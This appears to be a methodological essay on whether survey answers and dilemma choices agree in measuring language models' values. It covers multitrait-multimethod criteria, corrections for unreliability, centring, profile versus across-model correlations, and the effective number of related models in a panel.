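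A bias shared between methods can still distort the comparison with correlations inside a single method, because it need not change those correlations. In the same example, the correlation between the survey and dilemma measures of universalism would rise from .53 to .63, which exceeds the .55 correlation between benevolence and universalism within the dilemmas. Using two similar methods can thus make a measure seem to pass a test that it would fail with more independent ones.

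A researcher can take a validity correlation at face value only if the traits are unrelated and the methods are unrelated. In that case, correlations between different traits measured by different methods should be zero. But zeros don't prove that both conditions hold, because a negative correlation between traits can cancel a positive one between methods. This is a particular risk with values, because some of Schwartz's values oppose each other and centring the scores adds further negative correlations.

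Campbell and Fiske use data on mechanical and electrical knowledge, tested by verbal and pictorial questions, to show how hard the mixed entries can be to interpret. Scores on the same subject correlated .61 and .51 between the two formats. But scores that differed in both subject and format correlated .49 and .45. The second pair of correlations could reflect a general competence gained in workshops, or factors common to both formats, such as multiple-choice questions, answer sheets and people's motivation to do well in tests. Deciding between these explanations would require more independent traits and more varied methods.

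### Correcting for unreliability

Random error lowers correlations, so two methods may agree better than their raw correlation suggests. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = r_xy / √(r_xx r_yy).

Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between the survey and dilemma measures of benevolence from .39 to .39 / √(.80 × .65), or about .54. The competing correlation with universalism also rises, from .46 to .62, so benevolence still fails. If only the correlations for the same value were corrected, benevolence would appear to pass, because .54 is higher than .46.

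The correction matters most when the methods differ in reliability. Campbell and Fiske warn that an unreliable second test can make the method variance in the first look larger than it is, because it weakens the correlations between the two tests but not those within the first.

The formula removes only random error. A consistent habit, such as choosing high numbers, counts as reliable and stays in the corrected figure. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated and that the reliabilities are accurate. If a researcher estimates reliability by repeating a survey at temperature 0, the estimate will be close to 1 and the correction will leave the correlation almost unchanged, even if relabelling the options would change many of the answers. If the reliability estimates are too low, the corrected correlation will be too high and may exceed 1. In a small panel of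 models, the correction magnifies sampling error along with the correlation.

The choice of reliability index can also matter a great deal. Serapio-García and colleagues calculated three for each personality scale. For the conscientiousness scale answered by Google's PaLM 62B, Cronbach's alpha was −.55, Guttman's lambda-6 was .93 and McDonald's omega was 1.00. The scale needs no correction if omega is used, but the correction can't be calculated with alpha because it would require the square root of a negative number. Someone who had calculated only omega would have thought the scale perfectly reliable, but the team required all three indices to reach .70 and judged it unacceptable.

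This kind of correction doesn't help if the respondents hardly differ. Campbell and Fiske note that a narrow range on a trait lowers both its reliability and its correlations with other measures, and that the matrix is especially hard to interpret when the range is narrower for some traits than for others. If almost every model in a panel gave benevolence the same high priority, benevolence scores from even two good methods could correlate weakly because the models would differ so little.

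### How human measures fared

Most of the human measures that Campbell and Fiske examined did badly. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Kelley and Krey, the methods were ratings by classmates and a word-association test. The correlations between the methods for the same trait were tiny:

| Trait | Ratings with association test |
| --- | --- |
| Courtesy | .13 |
| Honesty | .12 |
| Poise | .10 |
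| School drive | .16 |

Different traits, by contrast, correlated between .63 and .78 within the classmates' ratings. These correlations were nearly as high as the ratings' reliabilities, which were .74 to .89, so the children hardly distinguished a courteous classmate from an honest one. The association test had reliabilities of only .28 to .42, which explains some of the weak agreement but not the strong correlations within the ratings.

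Method variance can occur even when subjects cannot understand questions. In a 1937 study of drives in rats, Anderson measured hunger and thirst with an obstruction box and an activity wheel. On the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated .87, about as highly as each correlated with itself on retesting (.83 and .92). Hunger measured by the box correlated only .48 with hunger measured by the wheel.

Campbell and Fiske then looked for a more favourable case and chose ratings of 124 first-year clinical psychology students on 22 traits, made by the students themselves, by teammates who had lived with them for six days, and by assessment staff. The results were much better, with 13 traits showing validity well above chance in all three pairings of raters. But none of the 22 always correlated more highly with itself than with other traits across raters. For example, students' ratings of their own assertiveness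 correlated .46 with their teammates' ratings of it, but .48 with their teammates' ratings of how talkative they were. Campbell and Fiske recognised that a difference that small could be chance. They believed that a sample of five of these traits was typical of the best validity that personality ratings could then offer.

These results are a useful standard for language models. A weak correlation between two methods, or a strong correlation between two values measured by the same survey, would not by itself distinguish a model from people.

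### Applying the criteria to latent correlations

The original procedure has no formal test of whether .39 is really lower than .46, and with 60 models, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. It also uses raw correlations, which random error weakens by different amounts. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, address both problems by applying the same criteria to latent correlations.

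A latent variable is a quantity inferred from what several items have in common. To measure security as a latent variable in a survey, a researcher would enter the answers to several security items separately instead of averaging them. A statistical model called confirmatory factor analysis then estimates one latent variable, or factor, for each combination of value and method, along with the correlations between these factors. The model corrects these correlations for unreliability and also tests whether the items are related in the way the researcher assumed, which the simple correction formula does not test.

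Marsh and colleagues demonstrated this on 18,047 eighth-grade students from Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. They used five characteristics, including self-concept (how good students think they are at a subject) and extrinsic motivation, in each of five school subjects, which took the place of methods. Many questions differed only in the name of the subject, such as "I enjoy learning biology" and "I enjoy learning chemistry". The researchers allowed the errors on these questions to correlate, because shared wording could otherwise be mistaken for agreement.

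They then calculated the differences between correlations, each with a standard error:

| Comparison | Correlation | Difference from .51 (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-concept in maths and in physics | .51 | |
| Self-concept in maths, extrinsic motivation in physics | .20 | .31 (.012) |
| Self-concept and extrinsic motivation, both in maths | .35 | .16 (.015) |

Both differences are far larger than their standard errors, so self-concept passes these two comparisons. Over the whole matrix, the same characteristic in two subjects correlated .43 on average. That was .28 higher than the average for different characteristics in different subjects, but only .04 higher than the average for different characteristics in the same subject. With so many students, even the .04 difference is statistically clear, but it passes the comparison only narrowly.

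Marsh and colleagues also list a fifth guideline, which they describe as a corollary of the fourth criterion. The average correlation between traits should be about the same within each method. In the invented matrix above, the averages are .48 for the survey, .32 for the dilemmas and .37 for text. This again suggests that the survey adds the most to these correlations.

Their more far-reaching change is to treat traits and methods symmetrically. If the question is whether self-concept carries over from one subject to another, the .51 is the evidence of agreement and must exceed the .35. If the question is whether students have a general attitude to maths, the .35 is the evidence of agreement, and it falls short of the .51 by .16. Campbell and Fiske had noticed something similar in R. L. Thorndike's data on social intelligence. When they treated memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the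 traits, and social and abstract content as the methods, comprehension and vocabulary showed some validity, although social intelligence had shown none.

A difference between methods can be a nuisance or a finding, depending on the research question. Suppose a model gives security more weight when it advises others than when it describes itself. A researcher who wants a single security score would treat this difference as method variance, but it may be the main finding for someone studying how models give advice.

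Latent correlations do not remove method variance. If every security item in a survey prompts the same habit of choosing high numbers, that habit becomes part of the factor, so researchers still need the criteria. For this approach, Marsh and colleagues recommend at least three items per factor and more than 200 respondents, far more than the 35 or 50 models in the panels described so far.

### When both methods are questionnaires

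In the personality matrix mentioned earlier, Serapio-García and colleagues treated two questionnaires, the IPIP-NEO and the Big Five Inventory, as separate methods. Both measure extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. They made a separate matrix for each model, so they calculated the correlations across 1,250 variations of the prompt, not across models. Each variation combined one of 50 short self-descriptions, such as that of a person who works in an animal shelter, with one of five ways of introducing each statement and one of five ways of presenting the answers.

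To show convergent validity, a model's scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had to correlate at least .60 on average. To show discriminant validity, this average had to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least .40. Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model trained to follow instructions, passed both tests, averaging .90 for the same trait and .39 for different traits. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed the convergent test at .84 but failed the discriminant test because its different traits correlated .55. PaLM 62B, which was not trained to follow instructions, failed both, averaging .05 for the same trait and .29 for different traits. The discriminant test used only correlations between the two questionnaires and left out the stricter comparison with different traits within one questionnaire.

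The methods differed little. The two questionnaires came from different research traditions, but both used a rating scale. The researchers also used the same combinations of self-description, introduction and answer options for both, and in each case calculated the model's choice from the probabilities of the options. A preference for the first option, or for high numbers, could therefore affect both sets of scores. The high correlations are good evidence that some models keep up a described character consistently across different sets of statements, but much weaker evidence that the character would show in the models' choices or writing.

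Human data in Campbell and Fiske's paper suggest how much a shared method can raise a correlation. In a 1952 study by Carroll, people's scores on a personality inventory correlated .52 on average with their own direct ratings of the same traits, but only .33 with their peers' ratings. Campbell and Fiske regarded the .52 as inflated because the inventory and the self-ratings shared method variance.

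A more recent study used a stronger contrast. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) covers models that play the part of human users, and its three methods include open-ended text scored by another language model. The researchers tested six narrow personality traits on sets of 75 personas. The average correlation between methods for the same trait was .73, still high, but the pass rates fell as the criteria became stricter:

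| Criterion | Share of 360 tests passed |
| --- | --- |
| Same-trait correlation significantly above zero | 99% |
| Higher than for different traits by different methods | 79% |
| Higher than for different traits by the same method | 71% |
| All three | 68% |

The failures were concentrated in certain traits. In two further datasets, respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity passed the discriminant comparisons only about 30 to 65 per cent of the time. Those two traits are closely related, much as benevolence and universalism are among values. The researchers had also given each persona a different character to express, which is an advantage that a panel of models may lack.

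## What is being correlated: models or values?

Researchers who report that two methods agree about models' values may have calculated either of two different correlations. An across-model correlation takes one value and shows whether the models that score high on it by one method also score high by the other. A profile correlation takes one model and shows whether the two methods put its values in the same order. Campbell and Fiske's matrix contains correlations across respondents, but most studies of language models report profile correlations.

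The same data can give opposite results. Each cell in the invented table below gives a model's survey rating of a value, from 1 to 6, followed by the percentage of relevant dilemmas in which the model chose the action that favoured that value.

| Model | Benevolence | Security | Achievement | Power | Profile correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5.6 / 80 | 4.8 / 55 | 3.4 / 45 | 2.2 / 30 | .96 |
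| B | 5.6 / 70 | 4.4 / 65 | 3.8 / 45 | 2.2 / 20 | .96 |
| C | 5.2 / 80 | 4.8 / 65 | 3.8 / 35 | 2.6 / 20 | .98 |
| D | 5.2 / 70 | 4.4 / 55 | 3.4 / 35 | 2.6 / 30 | .98 |
| **Across-model correlation** | .00 | .00 | .00 | .00 | |

For each of the four models, the value profiles from the two methods correlate at .96 or higher, because both methods put benevolence first and power last. But the survey doesn't help tell the models apart. In the survey, A and B rate benevolence higher than the other two models do, but A and C choose it most often.

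Two methods can also disagree about the profile of values within a model and still correlate highly across models. When Chiu and colleagues asked two models directly about their values, privacy ranked 14th, but it ranked first in the models' dilemma choices. If the dilemmas raised privacy by the same amount in every model of a larger panel, the across-model correlation for privacy could still be perfect. A uniform shift doesn't explain every disagreement, though. When Song and colleagues compared questionnaires with the probabilities of realistic answers, different values moved up or down in different models.

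Which correlation matters depends on the use. Choosing the more cautious of two models requires agreement across models, while predicting which value a particular model will put first requires agreement between profiles.

The two correlations also differ in real data. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) scored 5,001 Reddit posts on 26 psychological scales, including Schwartz's ten values. They extracted features from each post twice, once with word lists and once with GPT-4o. Both times, GPT-4o then filled in the questionnaires as if it were the post's author. Across posts, the two sets of scores for the same scale correlated only .06 on average, while within a post, the two profiles across the 26 scales correlated .71.

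Harry and colleagues conclude that the methods capture the same characteristics with different calibrations. But a fixed difference in calibration cannot produce the .06 correlation, because adding a constant to a scale or stretching it leaves its correlations unchanged. More likely, GPT-4o gave most posts a similar profile whichever features it received. The questionnaires' different ranges (1 to 5 for personality, −1 to 7 for values) could also make all the profiles look alike on their own, because the formula for the profile correlation uses the scores before standardisation.

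### A baseline for profile correlations

A simple check is to pair one respondent's profile from the first method with a different respondent's profile from the second. In the invented table, the 12 mismatched pairs of models have an average correlation of .97, the same as the four matched pairs. Model C's survey profile even correlates more strongly with model B's choices (.998) than with model C's own (.975). The high profile correlations are therefore no evidence that the survey measured anything specific to each model.

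The algebra shows why. Write model i's survey score for value j as m_j + d_ij, where m_j is the average for that value over all models and d_ij is the model's departure from it. Write its dilemma score as n_j + e_ij in the same way. The covariance between the two profiles, averaged over models, is

cov(m, n) + average of cov(d_i, e_i).

The first term comes from the profile that the models share, and the second comes from how they differ. In a large panel, mismatched pairs keep the first term but lose nearly all of the second. An across-model correlation depends only on d and e, so the shared profile cannot affect it.

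Different models give largely similar responses. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), 12 models took a hiring evaluation, and most pairs of models correlated above .7 in their answers. The exception was Qwen3-32B, which tended to respond very positively to negative questions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on everyday scenarios and found that their profiles correlated .99 to 1.00 with one another. When models' choices are that similar, one model's survey answers must correlate almost equally with its own choices and with another model's.

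Researchers can also subtract each value's panel average from every model's score, separately for each method, and then correlate what remains. In the invented table, this lowers the average profile correlation from .97 to −.04. The result depends on the panel, because adding a few unusual models changes the averages.

A profile shared across models may be accurate. If all current models really do put benevolence above power, two methods that both show this are right, and the result is worth knowing about models in general. But the same pattern would appear if benevolence merely sounded better than power in both the survey and the dilemmas. A mismatched baseline cannot separate these explanations, because it shows only how much of the agreement is specific to a model.

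### When models hardly differ

Across-model correlations have the opposite weakness. Even two good methods can correlate weakly on a value if the models hardly differ on it, and if the models do not differ at all, there is no variation to correlate.

Small differences lower the expected correlation well before that point. Suppose the true scores behind two methods correlate .80, and random error has a standard deviation of 0.2 in each. Each method's reliability is its true-score variance divided by its total variance, and the expected correlation is .80 times that reliability.

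| Standard deviation of true scores | Reliability | Expected correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | .94 | .75 |
| 0.2 | .50 | .40 |
| 0.1 | .20 | .16 |

The methods are equally precise in all three rows. If the first row described people and the last described models, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the methods stop working on models.

Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, ran into this problem with willingness to take risks. Their study has the across-model design that studies of values usually lack, although willingness to take risks isn't one of Schwartz's values. They gave 54 models questionnaires, choices between lotteries and sure payments, and people's written dilemmas, such as whether to start a new career. A language model then compared how risky their advice was. Among the 29 models that passed checks of competence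 and consistency, those with higher questionnaire scores gave riskier advice, but lottery scores did not predict how risky the advice was.

Lotteries with a $10 prize could hardly have predicted the advice, because many models chose whichever option had the higher expected value and so received the same score. Prizes from $1,000 to $1 billion separated the models better, but those scores did not predict the advice either, so lack of variance is only part of the explanation. Some Claude models seemed open to adventurous activities but cautious about money, which suggests that the lotteries and the questionnaires also measured different things.

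Models can score differently on a questionnaire without differing in the characteristic it is meant to measure. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared items that indicate a personality trait with items that indicate its opposite. Differences between people came mainly from the trait, whereas differences between the 56 models tested came mainly from a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item meant. Scores on two questionnaires could therefore correlate strongly because both reflect that tendency.

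### How centring changes the correlations

Centring subtracts each respondent's own mean from its scores. This does not change a profile correlation, because all of a model's scores shift by the same amount, but it can drastically change correlations across models.

Assume that all the values have equal variance and that each has the same average correlation with the others. If r is the raw correlation between two values measured by one method, the correlation after centring is

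r′ = (r − m) / (1 − m),

where m is the average of every entry in that method's correlation matrix, including the 1s on the diagonal. Take ten values in two groups of five, with raw correlations of .80 within a group and .50 between groups. Each row of the matrix then contains one 1, four entries of .80 and five of .50, so m is .67. After centring, the correlations within a group fall to (.80 − .67) / .33, or .39. Those between groups fall to (.50 − .67) / .33, or −.52.

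The raw scores suggest that models which rate one group of values highly also rate the other highly, while the centred scores suggest a conflict between the groups. Both descriptions are correct, because a centred score measures a value's importance relative to the model's other values. The centred scores are more informative if the .50 correlation came only from a habit of choosing high numbers. But if some models really endorse all ten values more strongly than others, centring has removed a real difference.

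Centring also changes correlations between methods. *EVIDIAL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had three language models judge how well conversations supported various symptoms of depression, and treated the judges as methods. Across judges, ratings of the same symptom correlated .514 and ratings of different symptoms .235. With centring, these correlations were .360 and −.025. Convergence looks weaker after centring, but the gap between same-symptom and different-symptom correlations widens from .279 to .385. A study of values that reported only one version could make its convergent or discriminant validity look better than it would in the other.

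### How many models a study needs

Even independent models with real differences leave much uncertainty in a small panel. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation is Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(N − 3) for N independent respondents. For r = .30, z is .310. With 25 models the standard error is .213, so the 95 per cent interval for z is .310 ± 1.96 × .213, or −.108 to .727. Converting the limits back gives correlations from −.11 to .62.

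| Models | Standard error of z | 95% interval for r = .30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | .378 | −.41 to .78 |
| 25 | .213 | −.11 to .62 |
| 56 | .137 | .04 to .52 |
| 106 | .099 | .12 to .46 |

With 25 models, the number in the self-report study mentioned earlier, an observed correlation of .30 is compatible with both no agreement and quite strong agreement. At that correlation, the confidence interval excludes zero only with 44 or more models. Campbell and Fiske's comparisons between correlations require even more.

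The sample size for a profile correlation is the number of values. With Schwartz's ten values, a profile correlation of .30 for one model has the same wide confidence interval as a correlation of .30 across ten models. That interval is only a rough guide, because the values are related and are not a random sample. Averaging the result over many models hardly reduces the uncertainty if they all have nearly the same profile.

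*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the largest survey panel in this field, with 106 models, 23 closed and 83 open. Each model answered 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, in 625 invented situations. The researchers converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values. In the multitrait-multimethod matrix, these scores fill only the cells for ten values measured by one method, so they provide no evidence of agreement between methods.

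The models appear to have similar value profiles. They formed a tight cluster at the edge of a map of value profiles that included about 95,000 people. Stimulation came first for 9 of the 12 closed models that Zhang and colleagues list in detail, including all six from OpenAI.

Part of that shared profile may come from the scoring. Five language models decided by majority vote which values each question measures. All five assigned a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence seems a more natural label. A question with two labels counts towards both values, so anything that raises a model's answer to it raises both scores. This increases the correlation between stimulation and conformity across models, even though Schwartz places them in opposing groups.

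### Related models add less information

The Fisher interval assumes that respondents are independent, but the 106 language models are not. Zhang and colleagues' results include 36 versions of Alibaba's Qwen, 14 of Meta's Llama and 12 of OpenAI's GPT. Many are different sizes of the same release, or a base model and the chat model that developers made by training it further. A chat model starts with its base model's weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, and developers usually train different sizes of a release on much the same data.

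A rough correction is possible if the panel consists of equal families of k models. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the shares of variance that lie between families for the first and second method. If the two methods are in fact unrelated, the variance of their across-model correlation is about

1 + (k − 1)ρ₁ρ₂

times what it would be for independent models. Dividing N by this factor gives an effective number of models. For 106 models in ten families, with 80 per cent of the variance between families by both methods, the factor is about 7.1 and the effective number about 15. The interval for r = .30 would then run from roughly −.25 to .70. With 50 per cent of the variance between families, the effective number would be about 31.

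Models from different companies can also resemble each other. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation ρ of .39, and the standard formula for correlated votes,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

gave only 2.18 independent votes. That number should not go into the Fisher formula. A bias that all nine models share makes their majority vote less reliable, but it cancels out of an across-model correlation, which depends only on differences between models. What distorts the correlation is resemblance within some groups and not others.

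Fish and colleagues found that scores clustered loosely by company, with Claude models towards the risk-taking end on both the questionnaire and the dilemmas. A few differences between companies could therefore account for much of the correlation. The team tested its prediction on five newer models, which loosely followed the earlier trend. But these came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all companies in the original panel, so the test is stronger evidence about new versions than about new families.

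Linguists have a similar problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a hierarchical model that divides each language's score into a part shared by its family and a part specific to the language, and estimates a correlation for each part. In one example, two grammatical features correlated across families, but the analysis could not determine whether they also correlated within families. Applying this method to language models would show whether a survey can distinguish two Qwen models from each other or only Qwen from Llama.

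The analysis needs a family tree of the models, but companies often don't disclose how their models are related. PhyloLM, a 2024 method described in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), estimates relatedness from outputs. It treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's continuation as a variant of that gene, then calculates a genetic distance between models. Models without a common ancestor could also produce similar outputs because their training data is similar, but either source of dependence matters for this analysis.

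### Personas, prompts and repeated runs as respondents

Independent models are scarce, but a single model can supply many respondents if its prompt is varied, as Serapio-García and colleagues did with 1,250 prompt variations. If the variations were independent, the standard error of z would be only .028, but they reused the same 50 self-descriptions, so they are not independent. Even a very precise result would show how one model responds to instructions, not whether two methods rank different models in the same way.

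Repeated runs are even less like separate respondents, because they differ only through random choices of words. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tested the idea by treating each complete questionnaire session as one person. In one setting, a small Mistral model's average answers were about as close to American averages as those of some Western countries are to each other. But the correlations between its answers were much further from the American pattern (a distance of 1.62) than any two human populations were from each other (.64 to .95). Each session was a single conversation, so earlier answers could influence later ones and create correlations unrelated to stable values.

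Personas supply larger differences, but they tend to make answers too consistent. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), language models answered surveys in the role of 100 real people, and the median correlation between items was .36 for the models and .25 for the people. If a model infers a general attitude from a persona and applies it to every question, correlations between different values will also be too high.

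Personas are more useful for testing the methods. Suppose that benevolence scores from a survey and a set of dilemmas have almost no correlation across models. A researcher could instruct one model to play characters who differ widely in benevolence and run both methods again. If the scores now correlate across characters, both methods can detect large differences, and the original models may have been too similar in benevolence. If the scores still don't correlate, at least one of the methods probably fails to detect even large differences, or the model does not stay in character.

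## Do surveys agree with dilemma choices?

On the evidence so far, a model's answers to abstract questions about values predict its choices in dilemmas poorly, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which answers researchers allow. Many researchers borrow terms from economics, calling the priorities a model gives in the abstract its stated preferences and those implied by its choices in described situations its revealed preferences. Most comparisons examine one model at a time, so they test whether its priorities stay the same between surveys and dilemmas, not whether a survey can tell models apart.

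### Sixteen values ranked twice

Privacy's rise from 14th place to first was part of a wider disagreement between the survey and dilemma rankings. Across all 16 values, Chiu and colleagues found a Spearman rank correlation of −.115 for GPT-4o and −.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With so few values, the rough 95 per cent intervals are wide, at −.58 to .40 and −.70 to .21 respectively. Close agreement is unlikely, but the results don't show that either model chooses against its stated priorities.

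Both rankings came from choices, because even the abstract questions made the models pick one of two values. The difference between rating and choosing therefore cannot explain the result. Unclear value names probably can't explain it either, because the stated rankings hardly moved when the researchers added a definition of each value. The new rankings correlated .976 and .991 with the originals, and −.118 and −.279 with the dilemma rankings.

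Random error is also an unlikely explanation. Chiu and colleagues measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract questions, across five wordings | .629 | .550 |
| Dilemmas, across five common settings | .692 | .762 |

If we treat these figures as reliabilities, which is only roughly right, a true correlation of .80 would produce an observed correlation of about .53 for GPT-4o and .52 for Claude.

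Chiu and colleagues conclude that choices are a more reliable measure than self-reports. But they varied the wording of the self-report questions and the setting of the dilemmas, so the two rows show different kinds of consistency. Any bias in how Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas would also recur in all five settings, which would raise alpha without making the ranking more accurate.

Part of the disagreement may arise because the abstract questions don't specify who is affected. In the dilemmas, privacy ranked 5.9 places higher on average when humans were affected than when other AI systems were. Justice ranked 6.9 places higher, and communication 6.3 places lower. A model answering an abstract question about privacy has to answer for some unstated mixture of these cases. If that mixture differs from the one in the dilemmas, privacy can get two different ranks even though the model treats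 each kind of case consistently.

### Letting a model decline to choose

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) reran the comparison on 24 models with the same values and dilemmas, but added two possible answers, one for equal preference and one for "it depends".

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models; about .2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
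| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Markedly higher; about .7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The models often chose the new neutral answers, whose share ranged from 48.2 to 100 per cent in the abstract questions. Mahajan and colleagues argue that a forced choice hides this indifference, because a model must pick a side even when it has almost no preference. At a temperature of 0, a model that leans 51 to 49 towards truthfulness over respect gives the same answer as one that leans 99 to 1. Allowing neutral answers removes many of these close calls, and the remaining comparisons agree better with the models' choices in the dilemmas.

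Removing answers such as "it depends" also changes what the ranking means. The researchers ranked the stated values by the share of comparisons each one won, counting only those in which the model made a choice. Every value appears in 150 abstract comparisons. Suppose a model makes a choice in 20 of privacy's comparisons and picks privacy in 16, while it makes a choice in 100 of care's and picks care in 75. Privacy then ranks above care, by 80 per cent to 75, although the model picked care far more often. The win rate also isn't adjusted for which values each one was compared with. If the model answers "it depends" whenever privacy meets another major value, privacy's win rate is based only on easier comparisons with values such as creativity.

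A correlation of .7 can therefore rest on quite a coarse distinction. Imagine that two methods agree about which eight values belong in the top half of the ranking, but that the order within each half is random. The mean ranks of the two halves are 4.5 and 12.5, each 4 places from the overall mean, so the expected covariance is 4², or 16. The variance of the ranks from 1 to 16 is 21.25. The expected correlation is

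16 / 21.25 ≈ .75.

Llama's result is thus compatible with agreement about which values are major and which are minor, and about nothing finer.

The wording may have contributed too. Chiu and colleagues asked, for example, which value the model leaned towards or found more important. When Mahajan and colleagues offered neutral answers, they also told the model that the two values conflict and asked which should generally take priority, which is closer to the situation in a dilemma. They describe their baseline as a reproduction of the earlier procedure, so some of the rise from .2 to .7 may be due to the new questions rather than the neutral answers.

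Discarding neutral answers is a bigger problem in the dilemmas, because some small Mistral models were neutral in nearly all of them. The researchers excluded models that were neutral more than 99 per cent of the time, but a model at 98 per cent would have stayed in, and its ranking of 16 values would have been based on only 60 of its 3,000 answers. Those 60 would also be unrepresentative, because a model is more likely to choose a side when one action is clearly better, and such easy dilemmas reveal the least about its priorities. Counting each neutral answer as half a win for both sides would keep all the dilemmas, but at 98 per cent neutrality the values would have almost equal scores.

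The fall to zero is therefore weak evidence that the models have different priorities in the abstract than in dilemmas. It fits better with Mahajan and colleagues' other suggestion, that many models have no clear ranking of all 16 values.

They also tried to make each model's choices match its stated ranking by giving it that ranking and telling it to choose the action supported by the higher-ranked value. Agreement rose for a few small models but fell for many others, including the Claude models. If a model followed the rule and saw the same values behind each action as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had when labeling them, its choices should have closely matched its ranking. Either the models did not follow the rule or they read the actions differently. If they read the actions differently, some of the original disagreement would come from the labels.

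### Survey ratings and everyday advice

A study with an actual survey found somewhat better agreement. Huang and colleagues gave ten models and 47 people the 40-item version of the PVQ, followed by questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote actions to express each of Schwartz's ten values in each situation. The researchers arranged these actions into 15,000 questions, each with four options expressing different values. A value's score was the share of questions in which the respondent chose the action expressing that value, minus the 10 per cent expected by chance.

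The average correlation between the survey profile and the choice profile was .32 for the models and .41 for the people. The figure for people is probably an underestimate, because each person answered only about 107 questions, and people gave the same answer to a repeated question 69.4 per cent of the time. The models' choices had much less random error, but their correlation is across only ten values, so it still has a rough interval from −.39 to .79.

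Chetvergov and colleagues likewise found only patchy agreement, with ratings predicting choices between conflicting values in ten of 35 model versions.

Newer models show the same kind of shift between survey and situation. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, compared the 40-item PVQ with answers to concrete conflicts in ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro. The models wrote their answers freely, and GPT-4o scored how well each one matched a value on a scale from 1 to 6. After centring, some values scored much higher or lower in the conflicts than in the survey:

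| Value | Mean change from survey to conflicts | Models with that direction of change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tradition | +0.78 | 10 of 10 |
| Self-direction | +0.65 | 8 of 10 |
| Benevolence | +0.64 | 10 of 10 |
| Power | −0.38 | 9 of 10 |
| Universalism | −0.53 | 8 of 10 |
| Conformity | −0.99 | 9 of 10 |

On average across the ten values, 7.8 models moved in the majority direction, compared with 6.2 if each model's direction were a coin toss. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues interpret the pattern as a move from broad ideals to pragmatic priorities. The choice of conflicts could also explain it, since any sensible answer would give tradition more weight in a situation where an old custom has an obvious practical use.

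### One shared profile or one best answer?

In Huang and colleagues' study, the models made nearly identical choices, with correlations of .99 to 1.00 between models. This may be because the models have the same values, or because each question has one option that best suits the situation.

Their sample question makes the second explanation plausible. A mother learns that her son's father plans to take the three-year-old to his new partner's house, despite an agreement to discuss such introductions first. She could insist on her parental right to be consulted, propose a meeting about the agreement, focus on how much fun the boy will have, or remind the father of family traditions. The instructions ask for the "most appropriate" or "best" action. A meeting is the obvious advice, and a model could recommend it without giving special priority to the value behind it.

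The choice profile averaged over all human participants correlated .99 with the models' average profile. This could mean that people and models have the same average priorities, but it could also mean that some options are better advice and both groups chose them.

Individual people differed from one another far more than individual models did, with correlations between pairs of people ranging from −.79 to .98 over the two tasks. Sampling error accounts for some of the sharp contrast that Huang and colleagues draw with the models' uniformity. Each person answered 107 questions, and each value was available in only about 43 of them, so the rate at which a person chose a value when it was available had a standard error of about 6.6 percentage points. If a person's true rates for the ten values also had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, two people with identical priorities would correlate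 only about .50 on average. Most of the models answered all 15,000 questions, so a fairer comparison would give each model its own random set of 107.

To separate shared leanings from obvious answers, researchers need questions on which people disagree. Huang and colleagues' data cannot identify such questions, because the 47 participants gave only about 5,000 answers to a pool of 15,000 questions. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, had ten people choose between two actions in each of 2,262 advice dilemmas. The dilemmas concern personality traits (empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness) rather than values, but the test would work equally well for values.

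On dilemmas where people split about evenly, an average of more than 83 per cent of the ten models, which came from different families, still recommended the same action. If each model had chosen by coin toss, the average would be 62 per cent. The models therefore share leanings that do not depend on one answer being obviously best to people. However, an even split among ten people is weak evidence that a dilemma is balanced, because it would occur about one time in ten even if 70 per cent of all people preferred one of the actions.

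Both explanations probably apply to Huang and colleagues' result. Models lean the same way on open questions, but correlations as high as .99 between models and between the two group averages are hard to explain unless the options also strongly influence the choices. To that extent, the correlation of .32 is between a model's survey answers and a property of the questions.

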